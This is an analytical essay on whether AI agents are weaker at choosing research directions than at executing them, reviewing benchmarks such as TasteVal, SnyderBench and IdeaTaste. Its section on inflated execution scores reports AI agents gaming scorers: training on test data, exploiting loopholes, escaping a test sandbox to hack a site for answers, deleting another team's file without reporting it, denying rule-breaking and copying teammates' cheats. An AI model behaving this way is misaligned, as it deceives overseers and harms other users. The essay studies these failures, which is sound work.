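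The models also cancelled fewer experiments partway through. The best human experts cancelled about 11% of the experiments they proposed, compared with less than 3% for Fable 5.1 and less than 1% for GPT-6 Astra. This is partly because Fable 5.1 tended to combine several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time. But the pattern also resembles the shadow evaluations, where agents drew firm conclusions from weak evidence. The models may have the same weakness on TasteVal without it doing much harm, because a Researcher who misreads one result soon gets another score that can correct the mistake.

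Recent models keep making progress for longer than older ones. Fable 5.1 improved its test score after the 30th GPU-hour in 43% of its runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5. Older models such as o1 often produced one working solution and used the rest of the budget to adjust its settings.

### Objections to TasteVal as a test of taste

**The task supplies the research problem.** The Researcher never has to decide whether the selection of multilingual training data is worth studying. Jaffe and Sherburn include problem selection in their definition of research taste but say that TasteVal does not measure it. An agent that always picked pointless questions could score the same as one that picked important ones.

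This omission affects their forecasts. When they put their trend into a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. That calculation assumes that problem selection improves as fast as experiment design. If it improves more slowly, late 2028 is too early.

**Feedback is quick and reliable.** Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and the validation set closely resembles the test set, so a Researcher soon learns whether an idea worked. At the frontier, researchers often have to invent their own measure of progress, which may be a poor one.

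To see how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks without the scoring function, the validation set or any scores. The instructions mentioned a hidden final score but did not explain how it worked. The compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. Both models lost a little over half their efficiency, although with only four tasks the drops could be due to chance.

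The models responded by building their own test sets. Opus 5.0 often guessed what the hidden data looked like and gathered similar public data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the final score badly. Choosing a good measure of progress is part of experiment design, and the newer model seems to have done it better.

No expert tried the altered tasks, so these results do not show that experts would cope better without a score. The multipliers of 0.54 and 0.057 compare models that could not see their scores with experts who could. Opus 5.5 did not attempt the altered tasks either. If its multiplier also halved, it would be about 1.15, roughly level with experts who still had the scoring function.

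Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and label 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models. It labeled none of them "invented", the category for submissions with a structural part that did not exist in the literature. The other labels were "tuned" (a known recipe with adjusted settings), "composed" (known methods combined in a new way) and "modified" (a change to the structure of at least one known method). None of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs, including ideas that had failed, counted as invented either.

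The human submissions contained no inventions either. Of the submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The absence of human inventions weakens the objection, because a test on which experts invent nothing can't show that models are less inventive than experts. But it doesn't establish that the two are equally inventive. With only about two dozen human runs, experts who invented something in one run in twenty would have about a 30% chance of producing no inventions. A 40-hour budget also favours reliable methods over risky new ones.

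**The test may measure optimisation instead of taste.** A sceptic can argue that TasteVal shows only that models have become good at raising a score. Kirgis and colleagues made this argument about verifiable tasks in general, and every TasteVal task is verifiable. Jaffe and Sherburn partly agree, attributing most of the progress to "shallow and moderate optimization", by which they mean tuning settings and adapting known methods in moderately difficult ways. They warn that progress may slow if further gains require new ideas.

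However, doing well on the test takes more than patiently adjusting settings. Most submissions from runs with a multiplier below 0.5 were tuned, while most of those from better runs combined several methods. The best models proposed about 24 experiments per run and the best experts about 49, so the models did not win by trying more things. This count somewhat understates how much the models tried, because one of their experiments could contain several training runs. An audit for cheating also found no violations in the final submissions of the four leading models in the table.

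Another way to distinguish judgment from trial and error is to ask models to predict results. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the earlier experiments and scores from the same runs, and asked them to predict each validation score. Repeating the previous score gave an average error of 0.608, on a scale that adjusts for how much the scores in each run usually change. Because of random variation, the lowest possible error is about 0.211. Models have closed about half the distance between these two figures, so they can predict some results, which pure trial and error wouldn't require. But their error is falling by only about 0.05 a year, and the study didn't test people on the same predictions.

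### How much of the gap TasteVal can rebut

For Opus 5.5, R(A, A) was higher than R(H, A), so putting the AI in charge of the experiments instead of a human did not make the results worse. This is evidence against the claim that agents are bad at choosing every kind of research direction.

Jaffe and Sherburn did not test R(A, H), in which an AI chooses and a human executes, so a gap remains possible. But if a model's choices would work equally well for human programmers, the loss from AI choosing on these tasks is zero or less. Any gap would then come from agents being better at execution, and a lab would have no reason to keep humans in charge of the experiments.

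The result does not carry over easily to open-ended research. Claude Opus 4.8 came close to the experts on TasteVal, with a compute multiplier of 0.84 and a performance multiplier of 1.01. The same model wrote both papers that reviewers rejected in the shadow evaluations. In those evaluations, it had no score to improve and had to decide what would count as an answer, which may be why it did so much worse. The scaffold and graders also differed, so the contrast does not prove that explanation.

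The runs without a scoring function support this view only weakly. Removing the score appeared to halve efficiency rather than eliminate it. But each task still had a fixed goal and a hidden number to measure it, which an open research question lacks, and Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the instructions so that success would not depend on luck.

TasteVal can therefore rebut the claimed gap when agents design experiments for a given problem and get fast, reliable feedback. It gives some reason to expect agents to do worse without such feedback, but no reason to expect them to fall further behind people. It provides no evidence about how well agents choose problems.

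## The view that execution versus direction is the wrong dividing line

A third view is that agents have uneven abilities, but that the line between choosing and executing research doesn't separate the strong abilities from the weak ones. Descriptions of the gap often confuse this line with the one between work that is easy to verify and work that is hard to verify. In *Does AI speed up research?*, Iyer says that research taste is the stage of research where AI contributes least, and also expects AI to find fewer important results where success is hard to verify. These are different claims, because some choices are easy to check and some parts of execution are not.

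People who redraw the boundary disagree about where it belongs, and two studies from November 2026 seem to put it in opposite places. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that recent models design studies well but mostly ask less valuable questions than a leading scholar. In computer science, *IdeaTaste* concluded that models take up the topics researchers work on but seldom arrive at the same approaches.

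### SnyderBench: good designs for less valuable questions

Hall and Myers named their test SnyderBench after James Snyder, a prominent political economist and one of Hall's former advisors. They asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each proposal had to pair an important question with a design that could credibly answer it. The models received summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste. Each model made 15 attempts, and together they produced more than 260 usable proposals.

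The graders were AI models and PhD candidates in American politics who did not know Snyder's work well. They saw pairs of proposals, one from a model and one condensed from a highly cited Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. For each pair, they judged which design would answer its own research question more convincingly. They also judged which proposal would teach them more about an important question or mechanism, assuming nobody knew the answers yet.

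Older models often proposed comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that had not. Such states usually differ in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence of the policy's effect. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. From January 2026, almost all new leading models beat Snyder's designs more often than not. These models looked for natural experiments, in which something close to chance divides otherwise similar people or places. For example, a study might compare districts a party narrowly won with districts it narrowly lost.

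*测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news summary of the results, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of its comparisons on design. The models did much worse on questions. No OpenAI model won more than half of its comparisons, and GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than some less capable models. Only Claude Fable 5.1 was clearly ahead of Snyder's papers.

Snyder's papers are a harder standard for questions than for designs. Some are decades old, and political scientists have since become stricter about inferring causes from data, so a modern design has an advantage. But the papers' questions are hard to beat, because papers become highly cited partly by asking questions that matter. A model equally good at both could therefore win on design and lose on questions. The change over time is better evidence of uneven ability, because design scores rose sharply against Snyder's work while most question scores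 stayed below half.

The two scores also affect each other. A narrow question is easier to answer convincingly, so a model can improve its design score by asking about something less important, which may explain some of the models' success on design. Snyder's designs also had to work with real data, whereas nobody tried to carry out the models' proposals. Hall and Myers found that their human graders did not consistently agree on the value of questions, which makes those scores harder to interpret.

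### IdeaTaste: how it compares proposals with later papers

*IdeaTaste* had agents search the literature published up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science and write more than 90,000 proposals. The areas were machine learning systems, code generation, automated research and world models, which predict how an environment will change. The study compared the proposals with 11,566 papers from the same areas that appeared between January and August 2026.

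Citation matching measures whether proposals build on the same sources as those papers. For any two documents, it divides the number of sources that both cite by the number that at least one cites. If a paper cites 20 sources and a proposal cites 10, with 5 in common, their similarity is 5/25 = 0.2. Each proposal's score is its similarity to the closest paper, and a is the average of these scores. Each paper's score is its similarity to the closest proposal, and b is the average of those. The final score, 2ab/(a + b), is high only if the proposals' citations resemble those of real papers and also cover most of the sources the papers cite.

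Idea matching compares the content of documents, which a language model first summarises in five parts: the type of contribution, problem, motivation, proposed approach and research plan. For each human paper, another model checks whether any of the five most similar proposals agrees with it on each part. Each part has a weight of −log₂(p), where p is the share of human papers that agree with another human paper on that part, so rarer agreements count for more. In machine learning systems, 28.3% of papers share their problem with another paper and 4.0% share their approach, so the weights are 1.8 and 4.6.

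Human papers don't match one another closely either, scoring 16% to 21% on citations and 11% to 14% on ideas, depending on the area. Models reached about 26% of this human level on citations and 18% on ideas. In absolute terms, the models matched only about 2% of the weighted content of human papers.

### Whether the models missed problems or approaches

In one example from *IdeaTaste*, a human-written paper and a proposal by the model Qwen3.8-27B address the same problem with different approaches. Some language models contain many sub-networks called experts and use only a few at a time, which causes delays when an expert has to be loaded from slower memory. The paper's method retrains the part of the model that selects experts so that it favours recently used ones. The proposal leaves the language model unchanged and tries to predict which experts it will need next. Another proposal by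 Qwen3.8-27B matches the paper's approach.

Part of the evidence that models take up human topics comes from comparing task labels in human papers and automated research. The human papers covered 200 tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash covered 192 when the scaffold assigned each agent a topic and let agents read one another's proposals, but only 36 when agents chose freely. So the model could work on most human topics but didn't choose them on its own.

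Comparing individual parts also complicates the conclusion. *IdeaTaste* published these results for two models, and the table averages them over the four areas and four agent setups.

| Share of human papers matched on | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other human papers | 24.3% | 35.9% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.4% | 12.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.04% |

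Both models matched more problems than approaches, but so did the human papers, because approaches are more specific. Llama 4 Scout reached 26% of the human level on problems and 31% on approaches, so it was not especially weak on approaches. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 8% on problems, 5% on approaches and 1% on research plans, which fits the conclusion better. But both models also missed most of the problems.

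The choice of models limits what these results show about the best agents. The other four were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3.8-27B and K2 Horizon. Several are small or belong to their developers' cheaper lines, and none is a leading model like those that did well on SnyderBench. Each agent also had at most 20 steps to search, plan and write.

### Whether unmatched ideas were overlooked or weaker

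A proposal that matches no human paper could be a good idea that nobody has tried. To test this, eleven reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 human papers without knowing their source. Half the proposals overlapped with a 2026 paper and half did not. If the unmatched proposals were good ideas that people had overlooked, they should have scored at least as well as the matched ones.

Unmatched AI proposals scored almost the same overall as matched ones, 37.9 out of 100 against 39.2, but reviewers gave them lower marks for feasibility (61.5 against 66.1) and expected success (46.6 against 54.2). On expected success, AI proposals trailed human papers by 15 points among matched documents and 26 among unmatched ones. About a third of that 11-point increase came from higher scores for the unmatched human papers.

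This is some evidence that the unmatched ideas were weaker, but reviewers had other reasons to favour the papers. They read the abstracts, and a finished paper's abstract often reports that the method worked. They also recognised most of the AI writing, labelling 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers. Reviewers who expected AI ideas to fail would have scored the proposals lower.

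The ratings also show that matching human ideas is not a measure of quality, as the researchers also note. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few and received the highest rating of the six models, 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5.

### Checkable and uncheckable work

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the shadow evaluations, instead divides research by how easily someone can check the result. This division would explain why Claude Opus 4.8 did so much better in Jaffe and Sherburn's test than in the shadow evaluations. It also fits the models' weak results on *TASTE*.

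*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a larger example, in which 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote studies and reviewed one another's work for twelve weeks. The agents checked work reliably when they ran the code, but they had few new ideas. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

SnyderBench is harder to explain this way, because models beat Snyder's papers on design even though no program can check whether a proposed study of American politics is convincing. A better boundary might be whether the field has agreed standards for the task. Textbooks explain what makes a causal comparison credible, so a model can learn the rules even without an automatic score, but there are no comparable rules for deciding which political question matters most.

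Even this version does not explain the results in *IdeaTaste*. Researchers can usually test an approach more easily than they can judge whether a problem was worth studying. If checkability were the main dividing line, models should have come closer to humans on approaches than on problems. Llama 4 Scout did, slightly, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash came closer on problems.

### Shallow and deep optimisation

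Another proposal is that agents are good at finding small, accessible improvements and bad at finding deep ones. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research to picking apples. A robot works cheaply but reaches only the lower part of the tree, while a human can reach all of it. The share of apples left is

λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on the human and the agent, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones.

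Suppose the agent can reach 60% of the apples and finds them at a rate of 1, while the human's rate is 0.25. After one unit of spending, an agent working alone leaves 62% of the apples and a human working alone leaves 78%. After eight units, the agent leaves 40% and the human leaves 14%. With these numbers, the best plan is to spend the first 1.5 units on the agent and the rest on the human.

The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, has produced both kinds of improvement. Human contestants introduced Muon, a new method for updating a model's weights, which cut training time by 21%. AI systems contributed smaller changes, such as replacing slow loops with faster library calls, which saved about 1.2%. But people also make shallow changes, and one of theirs just lowered a single setting from 30 to 15.

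Two later studies found a similar pattern. In *AutoRSE* (2026), agents tried to improve recommender systems, which suggest products or videos to users. Their experiments were 91.7% engineering adjustments, mostly combining models or tuning settings, and 8.3% changes to the underlying algorithm. Every combination of model and scaffold spent more than 80% of its experiments on engineering, but the scaffold affected which kind of engineering it did. For example, GPT-5.5 mainly tuned settings in one scaffold and combined models in another.

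*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) classified the best solutions that agents produced on AI research and development tasks. Of 252 solutions, 111 stacked several established techniques, 16 exploited loopholes in the scoring, and at most three were novel.

This boundary explains how agents can make fast progress on a benchmark and then stall. It is different from the boundary between choosing and executing, because someone has to choose a shallow improvement as well as carry it out. But agents that lack deep ideas are not necessarily worse than people in this respect, since the human experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's test invented nothing either. Depth also doesn't explain why the agent in the shadow evaluations gave up on six ideas after weak tests, because better tests would not have required a deep insight.

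The distinction between shallow and deep work also risks being circular, because Cunningham and Shetty define a low-hanging improvement as one that an agent can make. Under that definition, agents can never fail at shallow work or succeed at deep work. To test the claim, researchers would need to rate the depth of an improvement without knowing who found it. The boundary also moves as AI models improve. Cunningham and Shetty published their model in April 2026, and by November Hall and Myers noted that AI was rapidly solving very complex open problems in mathematics.

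### First ideas and recovery from failure

The weakness might instead appear only after an agent starts getting results. That would explain the shadow evaluations, in which reviewers liked the opening hypotheses but not what the agents did when their tests failed.

In *Fork-and-Flush*, Papailiopoulos (2026) found direct evidence that agents get stuck. Separate runs of the same agent on the same task often levelled off at very different scores, and the differences persisted even with much more computing. Each run kept producing solutions similar to its earlier ones, a pattern Papailiopoulos calls an "idea basin". As a remedy, Papailiopoulos split the run into several branches at regular intervals. Every branch kept the files produced so far but started with an empty conversation, and the agent continued from whichever branch scored highest.

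Across 13 research and engineering tasks, this improved the average score by 66.0% over a single run and by 44.4% over picking the best of several separate runs, with the same total compute. So an agent that seems to have run out of ideas may still find better ones once its earlier conversation is removed. Some of the benefit may come from selecting the best branch repeatedly instead of once at the end. The method also needs a score to select branches, and an open research question doesn't have one.

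Trouble with recovery can't explain the results of SnyderBench or *IdeaTaste*, because the models in those studies wrote proposals without running any experiments, so any weakness was in their first ideas. Other evidence points to both weak first ideas and trouble with recovery. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that in research they reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

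### One good idea and a varied population of ideas

All of these boundaries concern the quality of one agent's work. But a research community also needs people to try different things, and a thousand agents with the same sensible idea contribute little more than one would.

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) measured how similar agents' ideas are to one another. They gave agents sets of five related papers and collected 219,655 ideas across 12 scientific fields. They converted each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated the average distance between ideas in the same research area. The distance was 0.554 for AI ideas, 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for human papers. Switching to another model helped little, because ideas from different models were still closer together (0.570) than human papers. Mathematics was the only field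 without this pattern.

The AI ideas also stayed closer to the five starting papers, at a distance of 0.322 compared with 0.410 for later human papers. That comparison is less fair because the agents built on all five papers, while a later human paper only had to cite one of them. Four of the five models were small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters, but the fifth, GPT-5.4, produced the least varied ideas, so the lack of variety isn't limited to small models.

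*Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) reports an experiment with leading models. When 120 agents each chose an AI safety project, their choices were as crowded as if they had split evenly over about 60 projects. When agents instead listed options, weighted them by promise and let a random number generator choose, their choices were as spread out as an even split over about 890 projects. Listing options and then picking a favourite did not clearly reduce the crowding.

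The random draw did not improve any agent's judgment. Each of the original choices might have been reasonable for an agent working alone, but copies of a model tend to prefer the same project. The weakness is therefore in the group's combined choices, and a test that grades one proposal at a time can't detect it. The draw may also send some agents to worse projects, an effect Fantl's team could not measure.

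Variety can matter within a single project too. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) changed agents' prompts to make their initial ideas more alike. The share of competitions in which the agents won a medal fell by about 7 to 8 percentage points on a smaller version of MLE-Bench.

Sameness helps explain why DeepSeek-V4-Flash covered so few tasks in *IdeaTaste* when its agents chose freely, but it does not explain the low rate of idea matching in general. In machine learning systems, K2 Horizon's proposals were at best almost as varied as the human papers (84.6% compared with 85.0%), but they scored only 1.3% on idea matching, compared with 13.6% for the papers. Sameness also cannot explain the less valuable questions on SnyderBench, because graders compared proposals in pairs.

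### Whether the studies contradict one another

Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the same words. The studies also give agents different amounts of help before asking them to choose.

| Study | What the agent receives | What the agent chooses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnyderBench | A field and a type of study | Question and design | Value of the question |
| IdeaTaste | A research area, sometimes a topic | Problem, approach and plan | Few matches with human ideas, and low expected success |
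| TasteVal | A problem and a score | Experiments | None relative to experts for the best model |
| Shadow evaluations | A research question | Hypotheses, tests and when to change course | Weak tests and poor responses to failure |

A "direction" in *IdeaTaste*, a task combined with a method, is much broader than a question on SnyderBench. A model can pick a popular topic and then ask an unimportant question about it, so both findings can be true.

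The studies also used different scoring criteria. SnyderBench graders chose the better design, while *IdeaTaste* measured whether an approach resembled a human one. An excellent design that no researcher had thought of would win on SnyderBench but get no credit for its approach in *IdeaTaste*'s idea matching.

*IdeaTaste*'s blind reviews are easier to compare with SnyderBench because they measured quality, and the two sets of results differ. In the blind reviews, AI proposals trailed human papers by 11 points on soundness and 9 on contribution, whereas on SnyderBench recent models were ahead on design and mostly behind on questions.

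The choice of models may explain much of this difference. Without Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six, the shortfall in soundness shrinks from 11 points to 6. DeepSeek-V4-Flash slightly outscored the human papers on soundness and beat them by 10 points on contribution, although reviewers saw only 16 of its proposals. The fields and graders also differed. Putting proposals from SnyderBench's strongest models through *IdeaTaste*'s blind review would show whether the conflict persists.

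If SnyderBench is right, a lab that treated "choosing" as a single ability would divide the work badly. To keep control of the questions, people would also keep control of research design, which the models do well. But the gap between directing research and carrying it out could still be real. If poor questions damage research more than good designs improve it, projects that agents direct and humans carry out would still turn out worse than projects with the roles reversed.

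## Whether execution scores are inflated

An agent can score well on an execution benchmark without being good at execution. It may have seen the answers, or it may have tricked the scoring program. The benchmark may also contain only tasks that a program can score, which may be the tasks agents do best. Contamination and cheating make a score wrong even for the tasks in the test. If the choice of tasks is narrow, the score can be correct for those tasks but a poor guide to the rest of execution.

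### Answers the agent has already seen

Suppose an agent can solve half of a benchmark's tasks without having seen the solutions, but its training data contain the solutions to a fifth of the tasks. If it gets all of that fifth right and half of the rest, it scores 60% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) instead of 50%.

An agent with internet access can also look for answers during the test. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information that the evaluators did not intend it to have and that it would not have in real use. One of NIST's examples comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Developers have already fixed these bugs, so an agent might find a later version of the software and copy the fix. In July 2026, OpenAI agents even broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data,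 to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

MLE-Bench was an obvious candidate for contamination because its tasks come from Kaggle competitions, whose contestants often publish their code and discuss winning methods on the site's forums. When OpenAI researchers released the benchmark in 2024, they tested GPT-4o for this. They estimated its familiarity with each competition's web pages from how well it predicted their text, and found no link between familiarity and score. They also rewrote the task descriptions to hide which competition each came from. If GPT-4o had relied on memorized solutions, this should have lowered its score, but it scored about the same.

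These results are reassuring about GPT-4o, but they may not hold for the models of 2026, which may have memorised more. Rewriting a competition's description also leaves its data unchanged, so a model might still recognise the competition from the column names.

Evaluators can instead use tasks written after a model's training ended. If the model does much worse on these than on older tasks, contamination is a likely reason, unless the new tasks are also harder. A model can't have memorized the solution to a new task, but it might find one online, so some evaluators also keep their tasks private. Jaffe and Sherburn required that no solution to a TasteVal task exist online, and that reusing the solution to a similar problem not be enough for a high score. They spent about 30 hours on each task and had people and AI models try to break it. The shadow evaluations got the same protection by using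 unpublished papers.

These designs keep contamination out but don't show how much it raises scores on older benchmarks. Measuring that would require running the same agents on public and private tasks of equal difficulty.

### Cheating on the scorer

Reward hacking is when an agent passes a task's checks without doing the intended work. In machine-learning research, a simple way to cheat is to train a model on the data that will be used to score it. This was the most common violation in Jaffe and Sherburn's audit of TasteVal, accounting for a third of the invalid submissions.

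Researchers usually detect cheating by reading the agent's transcript. Jaffe and Sherburn used an auditor built on Claude Opus 5.5 to examine every run's transcripts and logs, then checked each flagged submission themselves. They discarded the submissions that had cheated and scored each affected run on a remaining one, so the published results are already corrected for confirmed cheating.

Auditors can miss cheating. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, uses an automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning and actions from start to finish. It tested the monitor on known examples of cheating and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. NIST gives a similar warning, although it had people confirm each case of successful cheating it reported. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in a benchmark of coding and command-line tasks, so that a program can detect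 when an agent uses one without anyone having to interpret a transcript.

Cheating rates vary widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The table combines rates from the tracker with others that InternetUA took from the same test.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
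|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios. Some of what Gray Swan counts as cheating would not raise a research score. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The deletion was harmful, but it differs from faking an experimental result.

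UK AISI found higher rates of attempted cheating for some earlier OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks that require finding a hidden string of characters. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news article on the results, reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), while Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five models, at 7.8%. Some models searched the web for existing solutions, and others probed the test software for leaked answers. The models did not always admit to breaking the rules when researchers asked them.

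Neither test used machine-learning research tasks. The closest figure for such tasks comes from *Beyond Final Scores*, in which 16 of the 252 best solutions (about 6%) exploited loopholes in the scoring.

On a pass-or-fail benchmark, cheating can raise the success rate by at most the share of runs in which the agent cheated and passed. If an agent passes 90% of its tasks and cheats in 4.1% of runs, it would pass at least 85.9% without cheating. If it cheats in 62.8% of runs, that figure could be as low as 27.2%. When scores have no upper limit, a single instance of cheating can distort the average much more.

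Agents can also cheat more often after seeing a teammate cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. A model's low cheating rate when working alone may therefore be a poor predictor of how often it will cheat in a research project where many agents share code and notes.

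### Tasks chosen because a program can score them

Even without leaks or cheating, most execution benchmarks leave out part of the job. Kirgis and colleagues note that automatic scoring limits a test to tasks that can be scored by measures fixed in advance. A program can check whether a classifier reaches a given accuracy, but it can't easily check whether the agent compared it fairly with a rival method or wrote a report another researcher could understand, both of which the agents in the shadow evaluations had trouble doing.

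The omission matters because tasks that are convenient for testing agents often resemble those companies use for reinforcement learning. An agent could do well on entirely new tasks of this kind and still be much weaker at the rest of execution.

Evaluators can't detect this problem with private tasks or audits. They have to add tasks that are harder to score, as METR did when it added more open-ended ones to its time-horizon measurements, or look at how agents do on the work researchers actually give them.

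### How often agents finish real research tasks

The most useful evidence of the latter kind is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on coding agents inside the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates. In October, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

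Contamination can't easily explain these numbers. The tasks came from OpenAI's own research, so most would have had no published solution to remember or find. The agents also had no public leaderboard to climb. In an earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), the company noted that attendance had fallen at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and that one team had stopped holding them. Researchers would be unlikely to give up that help if agents had merely memorised the answers to benchmarks.

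The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports similar evidence from Anthropic, which estimates that Claude led 26% of the work on its AI research in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. Claude counted as leading if it completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's ratings of its own work, which may be too generous.

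OpenAI's success rates also have problems. In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those are probably the tasks whose results are hardest to check, so the success rates may have a selection problem similar to that of benchmarks. OpenAI updated the method for November. If the new method also left out uncertain cases, and these made up 30% of tasks, a 46% success rate on the rest would mean an overall rate anywhere from 32% to 62%.

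The classifier might also have counted a task as successful because the agent wrongly reported success. Agents can cheat this way on real work too, although a researcher who tries to use the result may discover the fault.

Other features of the estimate make agents look worse. It counts only tasks completed without intervention, which excludes any task an agent finished after a single correction from a researcher. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data needed at least one intervention, so the remaining 54% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October can't all be treated as failed execution. Long tasks also involve small choices of direction, such as which explanation of a bug to test next, and some interventions may have corrected these choices rather than the code.

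Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. They may hold back tasks they expect agents to fail, which raises the success rate, or hand over harder ones as they come to trust the agents, which lowers it. OpenAI warned that changes in delegation could affect the trend.

### What the spread within execution means

Agents did far better at some kinds of execution than others. OpenAI put their success rate without intervention between August and mid-October at 79% for monitoring training runs for problems, but at 25% for writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

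An overall execution score therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks. An agent that did only these two kinds of work would succeed 52% of the time if they were equally common, about 74% if nine tasks in ten were monitoring, and about 30% if nine in ten were serving code. A change in the mix can also look like progress. Moving ten tasks in every hundred from serving code to monitoring would raise the success rate by 5.4 points even if the agent hadn't improved. To produce the whole 23-point rise in two-to-four-hour tasks this way, researchers would have had to move about 43 tasks in every hundred, which seems too large a change to be the full explanation.

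Some of the spread may arise because monitoring tasks could be shorter or simpler. But the spread is still a problem for the claim that agents have mastered execution and lack only judgment. Code for serving a model is ordinary engineering, and a program can test much of it for speed and correct output. Agents' low success at writing it doesn't fit a simple division between execution and choosing, or between easy-to-check and hard-to-check work.

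A weak step can also hold up a project whose other steps go well. If a project needed one monitoring task and one piece of code for serving a model, and success at one did not affect the other, an agent would complete both without help only about 20% of the time (0.79 × 0.25). Not every research project needs serving code, so the 25% success rate matters more for some projects than for others.

The spread does not show that agents execute badly by human standards. A new employee might also fail to finish three quarters of the serving tasks without asking a colleague for help. OpenAI's percentages have no matching human success rate, so they don't directly measure how much is lost when AI does the execution.

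### Whether contamination also raises direction scores

Leaked answers can raise an agent's scores for choosing research as well as for executing it. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that most tests of research judgment rely on completed research, either by having models rank finished papers or by comparing models' ideas with later high-impact papers. A model that has read those later papers may know which ideas worked, so it could recommend the right experiment by recalling the result rather than by using judgment.

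SnyderBench could have this problem even though it does not ask models to predict anything. Many of Snyder's papers are old enough for other political scientists to have followed them up with better methods. A model could borrow a later design or question and get credit for it, particularly from graders who do not know the study. This contamination would make models look better at choosing directions than they are, so removing it would widen the measured gap.

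*IdeaTaste* allows a rough check for leakage because it compared models' proposals with papers from 2026. If models had done well by recalling those papers, the most recently trained ones should have matched the most human ideas, but models trained before 2026 matched more. Only a few models were compared, and they differed in other ways, so this doesn't rule out leakage, but it gives no sign that leakage raised the scores.

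Shadow evaluations and TasteVal both prevent contamination, yet they give conflicting results on how well agents choose research directions. Contamination therefore can't be the main reason that results differ across studies of research taste.

### How far the corrections would narrow the gap

Contamination probably explains only a small part of the gap in current agents. The agents in the shadow evaluations completed the engineering on questions whose answers they could not have seen, and OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on new internal work. Scores on older public benchmarks may still be badly inflated, but they are no longer needed to show that agents are strong at engineering.

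Correcting for cheating rates of 1% to 4% would also take at most a few points off the best models' pass-or-fail scores, though the correction could be larger for groups of agents that copy one another's cheats. For a model that cheats in half of its runs, an unaudited execution score is nearly useless, and so is any gap calculated from it.

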